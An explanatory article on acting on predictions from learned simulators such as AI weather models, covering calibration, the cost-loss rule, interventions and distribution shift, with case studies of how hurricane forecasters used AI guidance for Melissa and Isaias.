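# Acting on simulator predictions when the simulator is itself an AI model

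## What it means to act on a learned simulator

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a system will behave, such as the atmosphere over the next ten days, an epidemic over the next month, or a power grid in the minutes after a line fails. For decades, people built simulators by writing down what they knew about the system. A physics-based model computes the future by solving equations. A mechanistic epidemic model starts from explicit assumptions about how infection spreads, such as how many people a sick person meets in a day. A learned simulator is instead a model, today usually a neural network, that engineers train on data until it predicts how the system evolves or responds. Engineers also call it an emulator or a surrogate if they train it to imitate a slower simulator.

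Learned simulators run very fast, and in weather forecasting they are now often more accurate than physics-based models. These strengths make it attractive to act on their predictions, for example by evacuating a coast, closing schools or resetting the generators on a grid. Whether this is safe depends at least as much on how people use the prediction as on how accurate the model is, because some decisions need information that an accurate forecast does not contain.

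### How the two kinds of model produce a forecast

In weather forecasting, both kinds of model usually start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft measure only parts of the atmosphere, so forecasters combine the measurements with a short-range forecast from a few hours earlier. The result, called an analysis, gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across a global grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, describes how it does this in *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

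A physics-based model starts from the analysis and uses the laws of motion and heat to compute how fast each of those values is changing. It then moves every value forward by a short step of time to get a new state of the atmosphere. It repeats both steps from the new state for as many days as the forecast covers.

A learned simulator also goes forward in steps, but it has no equations of motion inside it. It has a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets them. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, give the recipe for one such model. Each training example pairs an input with a target. The input is the state of the global atmosphere at some past moment and six hours before that moment. The target is the state six hours after it. The network computes a guess at the target, and a loss function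 turns the error into a single number. Here the loss is the mean squared error:

loss = average of (predicted value − actual value)²

The average covers all grid points and variables, and some variables count more than others. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples. The engineers repeated this 260,000 times on weather data from 1979 to 2022.

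A six-hour forecast is of little use for planning an evacuation, so the computer feeds the model's output back in as its next input. A ten-day forecast takes forty such passes. In the training just described, the network always starts from good data, but in a real forecast, after the first pass, it starts from its own slightly wrong output, and errors can accumulate. The engineers therefore added a second phase of training in which the model runs on from its own predictions, for one step at first and eventually for twelve, or 72 hours. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip.

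The choice of loss function affects a model's forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal chances, and will bring wind of 40 metres per second to one town and calm to the other. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of zero half the time and of 40² + 40² = 3,200 the other half, which averages 1,600. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800 every time. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards predicting 20 in both towns, although that cannot happen. Moldovan and colleagues acknowledge this smoothing, and suspect it is one reason why an earlier version of their model predicted heavy rain too rarely. That version also predicted negative rainfall in places, which a network can do unless its designers build in a limit, as they since have.

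The "actual" values in the training pairs come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The model fills the gaps in the observations, since nobody measured the wind at every point of the globe in 1979. Most current AI weather models were trained on the same reanalysis, ERA5, which reaches back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometres, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). Learned weather models therefore still depend on physics, because a physics-based model helped to make their training data and, according to *AIFS* (2024), they also relied on physics-based systems for the starting point of each real-time forecast.

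### Ensembles, calibration and digital twins

A single forecast doesn't indicate how far to trust it. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points or random draws, and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has a learned ensemble with 31 members, whose developers varied both the starting conditions and the network's weights (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). NOAA also pools these 31 forecasts with 31 from its physics-based ensemble. If 6 of the 62 forecasts predict hurricane-force wind in a town, the estimated probability is just under 10%.

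ECMWF has also changed the loss. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) trains the model by scoring a set of forecasts together against the weather that followed, whereas squared error scores a single forecast. The storm that might hit either town can then appear at full strength in A in half of the forecasts and in B in the rest.

Such a probability can be trusted only as far as past forecasts have been calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Ensembles can easily be miscalibrated. If all the members share a flaw, they will make the same error, and the probability will be too close to 0 or 1. Mixing two kinds of model gives some protection. Wang, Cui and colleagues found that the 62-member pool outperformed each of its halves on all the major atmospheric variables, though its forecasts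 of hurricane intensity were worse than those of the physics-based half alone.

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, such as a single aircraft engine or power grid, which its operators keep up to date with measurements from that system and use to make decisions about it. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) makes this two-way flow central to its definition. Measurements from a power grid update its twin, whose output then leads to changes in the grid, either automatically or through a human decision. The simulator inside a twin may be physics-based, learned or a mixture. A learned surrogate is attractive because it is fast, and a twin often has to produce its answer while there is still time to use it.

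### Where learned simulators are in use

The term "digital twin" dates from planning work at NASA around 2010, but learned simulators of global weather are more recent. After exploratory research in 2018, Google, Huawei and NVIDIA built models that outperformed the leading physics-based ones on many standard scores. ECMWF made its learned model operational on 25 February 2025, and NOAA launched its own suite on 17 December 2025 (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026).

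By late 2026, learned weather models were in everyday use. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts since 2025, combined with physics-based models and human judgement. Google DeepMind has since released a cyclone model openly, and claims in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it can give an extra day of warning. People who check the weather in Google Search or Maps may also be seeing a learned simulator's output, since *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, 2026) announced the model's arrival in both.

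According to NOAA's figures, its single-forecast AI model needs about 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based equivalent takes. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones considerably better five to six days ahead in the North Atlantic and the north-western Pacific, but it predicts their strength somewhat worse. An official deciding which counties to evacuate and an engineer deciding whether a roof will hold could therefore reasonably judge the model differently.

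### Warning, comparing and searching

People act on simulators in three broad ways, and each makes its own demands on the model.

In a warning, the simulator gives the probability of an outcome, and people protect themselves against that outcome. An evacuation does not affect the hurricane, so the model does not need to represent the evacuation. Its probabilities must be calibrated for the relevant place and lead time, including for severe events, which are rare and leave few past cases to check against.

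Comparing a few chosen actions is harder. A health ministry with three plans for school closures runs the simulator once for each plan and compares the predicted infections. The model has to respond to each plan as the real epidemic would. An error that raises all three predictions by the same amount does not change their ranking, but an error in the effect of closing schools can change which plan looks best. With only three plans, the ministry can at least have experts review each result, or run each plan through a slower simulator as well.

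Many learned simulators have no place to enter a plan in the first place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations*, call most emulators of the Earth system passive forecasters. In simplified form, such a model computes

next state = F(past states, outside conditions)

where the outside conditions are things like temperature and rainfall. A model for comparing actions needs a further input:

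next state = F(past states, outside conditions, action)

In an automatic search, an algorithm proposes thousands of actions, the simulator scores each one, and the algorithm keeps the best and tries variations on it. Grid engineers do something similar when they look for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's physical limits, a problem called AC optimal power flow. Learned simulators are especially useful for searching because they are fast enough to score so many candidates. But the model has to be right about every action the algorithm might try, including odd combinations that no operator or minister has ever used. Nobody looks at most of the candidates, and a single region of falsely good scores can lead the algorithm to pick a bad action.

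### The cost-loss rule

For warnings there is a simple rule, which meteorologists have used since at least the 1960s to study what forecasts are worth. Suppose that protection costs C, and that without protection the event causes an avoidable loss L. ("Avoidable" matters: damage that happens with or without the protection does not belong in L.) Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who waits pays L if the event comes and nothing if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from waiting is p × L. Protecting is cheaper on average when

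p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain the rule to users of ECMWF's forecasts in *Decisions, decisions…!*, where they take p to be the share of ensemble members in which the event occurs.

Suppose flood barriers cost a town 10 to put up, and an unprotected flood does damage of 100. The threshold for putting them up is then a flood probability of 10/100, or 10%. The model forecasts 7%, so the expected loss from waiting is 7, and the town waits. If the model is badly calibrated and the true probability is 12%, the expected loss is really 12, and the town should have put up the barriers even if no flood comes this time. Over a hundred such occasions, waiting would cost about 1,200, and putting up the barriers every time would cost 1,000.

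The same error of five percentage points would be harmless elsewhere on the scale. If the forecast is 40% and the true probability is 45%, the town puts up its barriers either way. A user needs forecasts that are calibrated around their own threshold. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a cost-loss ratio of one tenth as typical for users of weather warnings, so for many of them the forecasts that matter are low probabilities of uncommon events, which are hard to verify.

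A town can sometimes correct for a bad model. Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) show that the best action depends on how often the event follows a given forecast, rather than on the stated probability. If the town knew from experience that floods follow 12% of the model's 7% forecasts, it could put up the barriers when the forecast is 7%. To know this, it would need a long record of the same model's forecasts in similar conditions. A new model has no such record, and an existing record is less useful when the weather is unlike the past.

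Forecasts without probabilities serve many of these users badly. Palmer and Richardson studied forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. For users with a low or a high cost-loss ratio, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast was no more valuable than knowing how often such rain falls. The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio.

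The rule also assumes that only the average loss matters, which there is good reason to doubt. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes on about one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. The warning policy with the lowest average loss gave false alarms on 8% of hazard-free days, while the policy that best limited the total loss in a very bad month gave them on 23%. A town that a single flood could bankrupt may sensibly act at probabilities well below C / L.

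### When the action changes the outcome

This all assumes that p stays the same whether or not anyone acts. That is true enough for a hurricane, but a school closure is meant to change p, which raises three further difficulties.

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. Grid operators start reserve generators on days when they expect trouble, so past records may well show more blackouts on days with the reserves running than on days without. Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y given that X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when somebody intervenes to set X to x. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention as setting the variable "independently of the factors that normally determine it". P(blackout | reserves on) may be high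 because the operators were right to expect trouble. An operator deciding whether to start the reserves needs P(blackout | do(reserves on)), which is probably much lower.

A published forecast can also change what it forecasts. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. When a platform expects people to like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the video gets more clicks partly because of that placement. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses both examples. A change caused by people's response to a prediction is called a performative effect. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, and he thought natural events were not subject to them. A storm forecast does not affect the storm's track, though it does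 affect how many people are in the storm's path.

Model exploitation is the tendency of a search to select actions whose benefit the simulator overestimates. Suppose a hundred closure plans would each prevent 1,000 infections, but the simulator's estimates range from 800 to 1,200 because of errors. The search returns the plan with an estimate near 1,200, so the health ministry expects about 200 more prevented infections than it will get. The choice of plan does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. If the plans differ in quality, the search can choose a bad plan over a good one because the simulator overestimates the bad plan's benefit.

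### What a score on past data leaves out

People usually test a learned simulator by holding some past data out of training, perhaps the most recent year, and measuring the model's errors on it. This is a sensible test of forecasting, but it does not test for any of the three difficulties above, so a good score does not rule them out.

Testing on held-out data does not check predictions about interventions, because the held-out data generally contain the same coincidences as the training data. Yao and colleagues mention chemical experiments in which the amount of catalyst is always a fixed fraction of the amount of the reacting substance. One model could attribute a faster reaction entirely to the catalyst and another entirely to the reacting substance, yet both would make identical predictions for every experiment in the records, including the held-out ones. Their predictions differ only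 when a chemist adds catalyst without changing the amount of the reacting substance, and by then the chemist has already acted on one of the models.

A learned simulator that accepts actions as input may still predict their effects wrongly. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a forest model that treats changes in tree height as actions. Its training examples used height changes from an existing simulation of forest growth. Logging and a year of slow growth might leave trees at the same height but quite different amounts of carbon in the soil. The experiments showed that predictions moved in a sensible order as the height change grew, but did not compare those predictions with a forest that had been logged.

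Performative effects, in which people's responses to a forecast change the outcome, are missing from the held-out year because nobody had the new model's forecasts then. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that, in general, existing data can't be used to tell how a model will perform once it is in use. This limitation matters most where people respond strongly to forecasts and hardly applies where nobody reads them.

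A good test score does not rule out model exploitation, because the score is an average over situations that arose on their own, while a search looks for the actions with the best predicted results. If a simulator is accurate in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 but the error in the remaining case makes a bad action look excellent, a thorough search will find that action.

Actions can also produce distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those in which people use it. The training data may include nothing like a grid with new kinds of generators or a city that has closed its schools for the first time. The National Academies warn that as a real system changes over its lifetime, it can enter states far from those engineers had in mind when they first checked its digital twin.

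Past seasons are a fair test of a learned hurricane model because neither the forecast nor the evacuation changes the storm, and no algorithm selects storms based on the model's predictions. This holds as long as the next storm resembles the earlier ones.

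## Hurricanes Melissa and Isaias: how forecasters used an AI model

The US National Hurricane Center issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Its forecasters began using AI weather models in 2025. Since then, the AI models and the physics-based models have disagreed twice as a dangerous storm approached land, first with Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, and then with Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. The forecasters explain their reasoning in a short text called a discussion, published with every forecast, so anyone can read what they did with the AI predictions and why.

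### The models on the forecaster's desk

Every six hours while a storm is active, a forecaster predicts the position of its centre and its maximum wind at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The forecaster draws on many models, including NOAA's global physics-based model, the GFS, and two physics-based models built for hurricanes, HAFS-A and HAFS-B. Another, HCCA, is a weighted combination of models that corrects each one for its past errors.

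Google DeepMind worked with the Center to develop the AI model that mattered most in both storms, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. In 2025 the model produced an ensemble of 50 forecasts. Forecasters average these into one track and one strength, called the ensemble mean, and also count how many of the 50 show the storm reaching a given strength.

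Forecasters measure a hurricane's strength by its wind speed in knots (one knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour) and sort hurricanes into five categories. Category 3 and above counts as a major hurricane, and Category 5 starts at 137 knots. The National Hurricane Center forecasts wind in steps of five knots, so its highest Category 4 forecast is 135 knots and its lowest Category 5 forecast is 140.

### Melissa, October 2025

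Melissa formed on 21 October with winds of 45 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) reports that the GFS and one regional hurricane model predicted a northeast track, while other models predicted that the storm would stall or drift west. In most members of the GFS, ECMWF and DeepMind ensembles, it stayed in the Caribbean. The forecasters put the official track between DeepMind's mean and HCCA. That afternoon, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025), they gave a physical reason for doubting the GFS. Strong wind shear, a change of wind with height, was tilting the storm, and a tilted storm would probably stall instead of turning northeast.

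The first forecast of Melissa's strength was too low. Forecasters expected "slow and steady" strengthening, to 70 knots by the morning of 26 October, but by then Melissa had winds of about 120 knots.

Two days later the models' forecasts had become much more alarming, though Melissa was still a disorganized storm with winds of 40 knots. All 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble predicted that it would become a major hurricane. The forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, predicted a peak of 125 knots in the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), and called it remarkable that some of the physics-based hurricane models predicted an even higher peak. DeepMind's mean track had also just jumped from the northeastern side of the range of models to the southwestern side, but Papin moved the official track only slightly south.

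On 25 October the Center issued three forecasts within twelve hours that show how it weighed the AI model. At 5 a.m. Melissa had winds of 60 knots, and 41 of the 50 DeepMind members showed it as a Category 4 or 5 hurricane by Monday afternoon, 60 hours later. The forecaster, Berg, kept the official forecast peak at 135 knots, according to the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025).

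At 11 a.m., roughly 40 of the 50 ensemble members showed the storm reaching Category 5 at some point. Papin, back on duty, also kept the intensity forecast at 135 knots, writing in the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty".

Melissa's strength would depend partly on its path, because hurricanes gain strength over warm water and lose it over land. ECMWF's physics-based model and both HAFS models predicted that Melissa would drift west-northwest, towards Jamaica, over the next day or so. The AI models predicted a path west or even west-southwest, which would keep it over very warm sea for longer. If the physics-based models were right, Melissa might reach Jamaica's mountains before it could become a Category 5 hurricane. Papin did not explain this at 11 a.m., but wrote six hours later that little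 would prevent Melissa from strengthening as long as it stayed far enough south of Jamaica.

Papin otherwise relied on AI guidance, describing the AI models in the same discussion as the season's best for tracks and setting the strength forecast closer to DeepMind's mean than to any other model. Still, 40 members out of 50 means an 80% chance only if the ensemble is calibrated, and there was little to check that against because the season had produced only two earlier Category 5 hurricanes, Erin and Humberto. Such storms are also rare in the training data, which raises the separate question of whether learned models can predict events when trained on few examples of them. Researchers have tested this by withholding strong cyclones from training.

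At 5 p.m. Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, Category 5. The share of DeepMind members reaching that strength was still about four fifths, so the AI forecast was not what had changed. The Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) lists the new evidence:

- Melissa had strengthened to 80 knots, an eye was forming, and a satellite had picked up a ring pattern that often comes before rapid strengthening.
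- The tracks had drawn closer together, and even the GFS now had Melissa hitting Jamaica.
- HAFS-A, a physics-based model, also predicted a Category 5 peak in 48 hours.

Melissa then strengthened by 50 knots in 24 hours. It also moved west-southwest for a while, as the AI models had predicted. On the morning of 26 October, the Center told Jamaica to "seek shelter now" in its *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025). The hurricane came ashore on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and did $8.8 billion of damage there, according to preliminary figures in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

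The Center's forecasters did well in this sequence. Four days before landfall they had predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with an error of only 11 nautical miles (20 kilometres) in its position. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, the Center had never before forecast Category 5 for a hurricane that was still so weak. They are a little generous in also crediting it with almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The 5 p.m. forecast had Melissa peaking over open water and weakening to 130 knots before it reached Jamaica, and in the next morning's discussion the forecasters still expected it to arrive as a Category 4.

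### What six hours of caution cost

Forecasters held back from predicting Category 5 on 25 October, which delayed that forecast by six hours and kept the predicted wind speed five knots lower until then. The higher number probably wouldn't have changed what anyone in Jamaica did. In the 5 a.m., 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. discussions, forecasters had told Jamaicans that "all preparations should be completed today", and Papin wrote at 5 p.m. that Category 4 and Category 5 landfalls differ very little in their effects. Under the cost-loss rule, the chance of a catastrophic hurricane was already far above the threshold for boarding up a house or moving to a shelter.

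Caution about the AI model would have done serious harm if it had concerned the track or the timing, or if the official forecast had stood at Category 1. A forecaster who ignored the AI model would still have had strong warnings about Melissa's strength, because the HAFS models predicted a Category 5 peak on and off for several days. Trusting the GFS track of 21 October would have been a more dangerous mistake, because it led away from Jamaica. But most members of the physics-based ensembles also contradicted that track, as did the shear. For Melissa, unlike Isaias, the AI model mostly strengthened a case that forecasters could have made without it.

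### Isaias, October 2026

Isaias crossed the Gulf of Mexico in early October 2026. The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land in Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

At 11 a.m. on 7 October the Center moved its forecast track east, though not as far east as DeepMind's mean or HCCA. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), forecasters issued watches for wind and storm surge because the predictions on the eastern side of the range showed a stronger, faster storm. A watch goes out about 48 hours before dangerous conditions and a warning about 36 hours before, so forecasters could not wait for the models to agree.

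Early the next morning, the two groups of models still predicted different tracks. Papin, on duty again, wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that the official track leaned on DeepMind's mean and HCCA because they had performed best that year. The official track crossed the coast near the Alabama-Florida border.

The warnings covered much more of the coast than the forecast track alone would suggest. The hurricane warning ran more than 300 kilometres, from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the eastern edge of Bay County in Florida. The storm surge warning was longer, running from the mouth of the Mississippi River to Steinhatchee in Florida. The Center's single forecast track mostly followed the AI models, but its warnings also covered parts of the coast where the physics-based models predicted landfall.

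Local messages followed the official forecast. In Louisiana, Gallinaro (2026, *Tropical Storm Isaias predicted to avoid Louisiana*) told listeners on 7 October that the storm did not look like a problem for the state. Further east, evacuation orders spread across Gulf cities (Atienza, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias rapidly intensifies, evacuation orders expand across Gulf cities*). The independent forecaster Lanza (2026, *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle*) said the storm could make landfall anywhere from Biloxi, Mississippi, to Florida's Big Bend, and urged people to prepare, particularly those between Mobile and Destin.

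Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 9:30 p.m. on 9 October, with winds of 105 miles per hour (170 kilometres per hour). It made landfall roughly 100 kilometres east of where the previous morning's official track crossed the coast. That is an ordinary error, as the Center's average 48-hour error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 99 kilometres. The positions in the same forecast implied a landfall within about two hours of the actual time, and Destin was well inside the hurricane warning.

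Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that the physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the right location. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also predicted the storm's track much better than their physics-based counterparts.

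HurriLab ranked the ensembles with a measure called the fair energy score, in which lower is better:

score = average distance from the members to the real storm − ½ × average distance between members

If every member puts the storm at the same point, 100 kilometres from its real position, the score is 100 − 0 = 100. If the members are instead spread evenly around the real position, each 100 kilometres from it, they lie about 127 kilometres apart on average and the score is about 36. Agreement among the members therefore doesn't improve the score when they agree on the wrong place. These results are preliminary and cover only one storm. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the introduction of AI models at the Center before starting the company, so he has a stake in how well they do. But a timing error of a full day is too large for choices of method to explain.

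Vetoing the AI models could have done real harm in this case. If forecasters had issued a warning 36 hours before a predicted landfall, and that prediction was 24 hours too late, people in Destin would have had about 12 hours to leave. They might at first have had no hurricane warning at all, because the forecast would have been centred on Mississippi. Forecasters would have noticed the storm speeding up and corrected the forecast, so 12 hours is a pessimistic figure. But a county that needs a day to evacuate could not have recovered the hours lost before the correction.

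### Did the AI beat the forecasters?

Near the end of the 2025 season, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) called DeepMind's model the star of the season. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reported that the model had beaten the Center's forecasts at most lead times for the second year in a row.

A warning does not change a storm's path, so the Center can grade a track forecast by comparing it with the actual track. The death toll is not a useful measure of forecast accuracy because evacuations change it. If a storm kills nobody, the forecast may have been excellent, or the storm may never have been dangerous.

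The Center's own evaluation for 2025 partly supports the press coverage. In the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's ensemble mean was slightly better than the official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparisons leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available. For the storms included, every model was scored on the same set of forecasts, so DeepMind's did not get an easier selection.

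The forecasts of storm strength were more evenly matched. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about level with DeepMind's at the other lead times. Neither was very accurate. The official error at 48 hours averaged 13.7 knots, above the target of 10, which the report attributes mainly to the many storms that strengthened very fast.

Forecasters did best on exactly those storms. Rapid intensification means a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and the Center grades forecasts of it with the critical success index:

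index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose storms intensify rapidly 20 times and a forecaster predicts it 12 times, 8 of them correctly. There are 8 hits, 12 misses and 4 false alarms, so the index is 8/24, or 0.33. The index doesn't count correct predictions that a storm won't intensify rapidly, which would be easy to make on most days. In the final report, which covers 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts caught more of the episodes and had a higher index than the models. The Center did not use the DeepMind model for most of that period, so the earlier preview by Cangialosi and colleagues, which covers only 2025 and includes DeepMind's mean, is more informative. The official forecasts also did better than the models in that preview.

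This evidence is limited in two ways. The charts include only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so they miss any false alarms about storms that never did. The preview also evaluates only the average of DeepMind's ensemble members. If 50 members all predict a sudden jump but at different times, their average rises gradually, and a forecaster can see the jump only by looking at the individual members.

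The forecasters see DeepMind's output before they write their own forecast, so some of the official forecast's skill comes from DeepMind, and "AI beat the forecasters" is also an odd description of the contest. The forecasters should be able to match the model on track by copying it, but in 2025 they did slightly worse than the model. The Center's own track results for that year don't fit what Hogsett, while still its science officer, told the National Weather Service, which was that the official forecast surpassed any individual model.

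The 2026 figures so far are preliminary and favour DeepMind more strongly. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and for the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry reports that DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones at five days, while its strength forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones and less accurate than HCCA's. Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, came after that date, so the Atlantic figures cover only weaker storms. Lowry says DeepMind was still ahead on track in both oceans in figures that include October. EconoTimes reports that the Center's director, Michael Brennan, told NPR that the official forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

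These results do not automatically apply to other AI models. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but it predicted strength less accurately than a simple forecast based on past averages. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength error by a factor of three when its developers tested it on 2025 storms. So far, the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

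### What the forecasters add

On 25 October 2025 Papin had aircraft measurements, radar images from Jamaica and satellite pictures of a forming eye. Models also take in such data, but not always well. ECMWF later asked in its newsletter whether Melissa was too small for its system to process properly, even though aircraft had measured the storm closely. A forecaster can see the eye in the satellite pictures and judge that the strengthening has begun.

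Forecasters can also compare models that fail in different ways, which is one reason to keep running the physics-based ones. When HAFS-A, a physics-based model, also predicted Category 5, that was stronger evidence than agreement from a few more members of DeepMind's ensemble would have been. Forecasters also turn the predictions into instructions. Much of Melissa's danger to Jamaica came from days of heavy rain before the strongest winds arrived, which a predicted track and wind speed do not convey.

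Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. A model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, as DeepMind's mean did on 23 October 2025, but an official who starts moving a hospital's patients in the morning cannot easily reverse the decision at noon. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one issue to the next than those of the main physics-based models and HCCA.

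A forecaster who waits to see whether a shift in the model's forecast is real will respond late when it is. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, at first jumped around far more than the official ones, yet Lowry reports that their track errors were much smaller overall. Some of DeepMind's lead at four and five days may come from the Center's habit of changing its forecasts gradually. The Center could probably follow the model more closely five days out without much harm, since few people have to act yet, but a forecast that swings back and forth does more damage two days out, when evacuations are under way.

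## Storms and heat beyond the training record

Category 5 hurricanes such as Melissa are rare but present in the data that AI weather models train on. Weather more extreme than anything in the training data is a harder test. A physics-based model computes such an event with the same equations it uses for an ordinary day, but a learned model has to extrapolate from milder examples, and nothing in its training guarantees that it can. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the record does not contain it. Gray swans are a form of distribution shift that occurs without any intervention, and a warming climate is making some of them more likely.

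Researchers have tested AI models on storms and heat beyond the training record by deleting storms from the training data and by checking forecasts of real record-breaking weather. The AI models did badly in the deletion experiment. Some studies of real records favor AI models and others don't, and the disagreement is largely about what counts as a fair comparison.

### Deleting the strongest cyclones

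Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from NVIDIA. They measured a cyclone's strength by the lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa). The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. From the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

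- the full data;
- the data without any moment when pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data with a quarter deleted at random but every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained 25 networks, five on each set, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached about Category 5, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

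One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour within a day in 2023. With the full training data, almost all of the 255 forecasts (5 networks times 51 starting states) showed Lee's central pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained with random deletions did about as well, so having less training data did not in itself make the forecasts worse. For the networks trained without strong cyclones, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering. The pressure stayed above 980 hPa in these forecasts, while in ERA5 it fell to about 960 hPa. An official who estimated the chance of a Category 5 hurricane by counting ensemble members would have put it at zero, because all of these networks had the same gap in their training.

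The other storms followed the same pattern. The networks predicted weakening even when the team started them from a state where the cyclone had already passed the 988 hPa threshold. Yet their scores for global weather, cyclone tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms were about as good as those of the fully trained networks, so nobody looking at the usual test scores would have noticed a problem.

The training data without strong cyclones had no tropical storms with pressure below 988 hPa, but it still had plenty of pressures that low, because winter storms outside the tropics often get that deep. These winter storms did not help the networks, probably because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from water vapour condensing near its centre, and very low pressure there comes with very strong wind. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and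 cold air, and their pressure can be low while the wind is moderate.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Category 5 cyclones there would intensify, and they forecast 3 of them about as well as the fully trained networks did. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms did much better on Atlantic storms than those trained without strong cyclones anywhere. Sun and colleagues had not expected this, because the input data implicitly encode location on the globe.

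The same group also found that two AI models forecast Dubai's April 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the highest amount in the training data for the region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's explanation that similar storms had occurred in other regions. The group calls this "translocation" to distinguish it from extrapolation.

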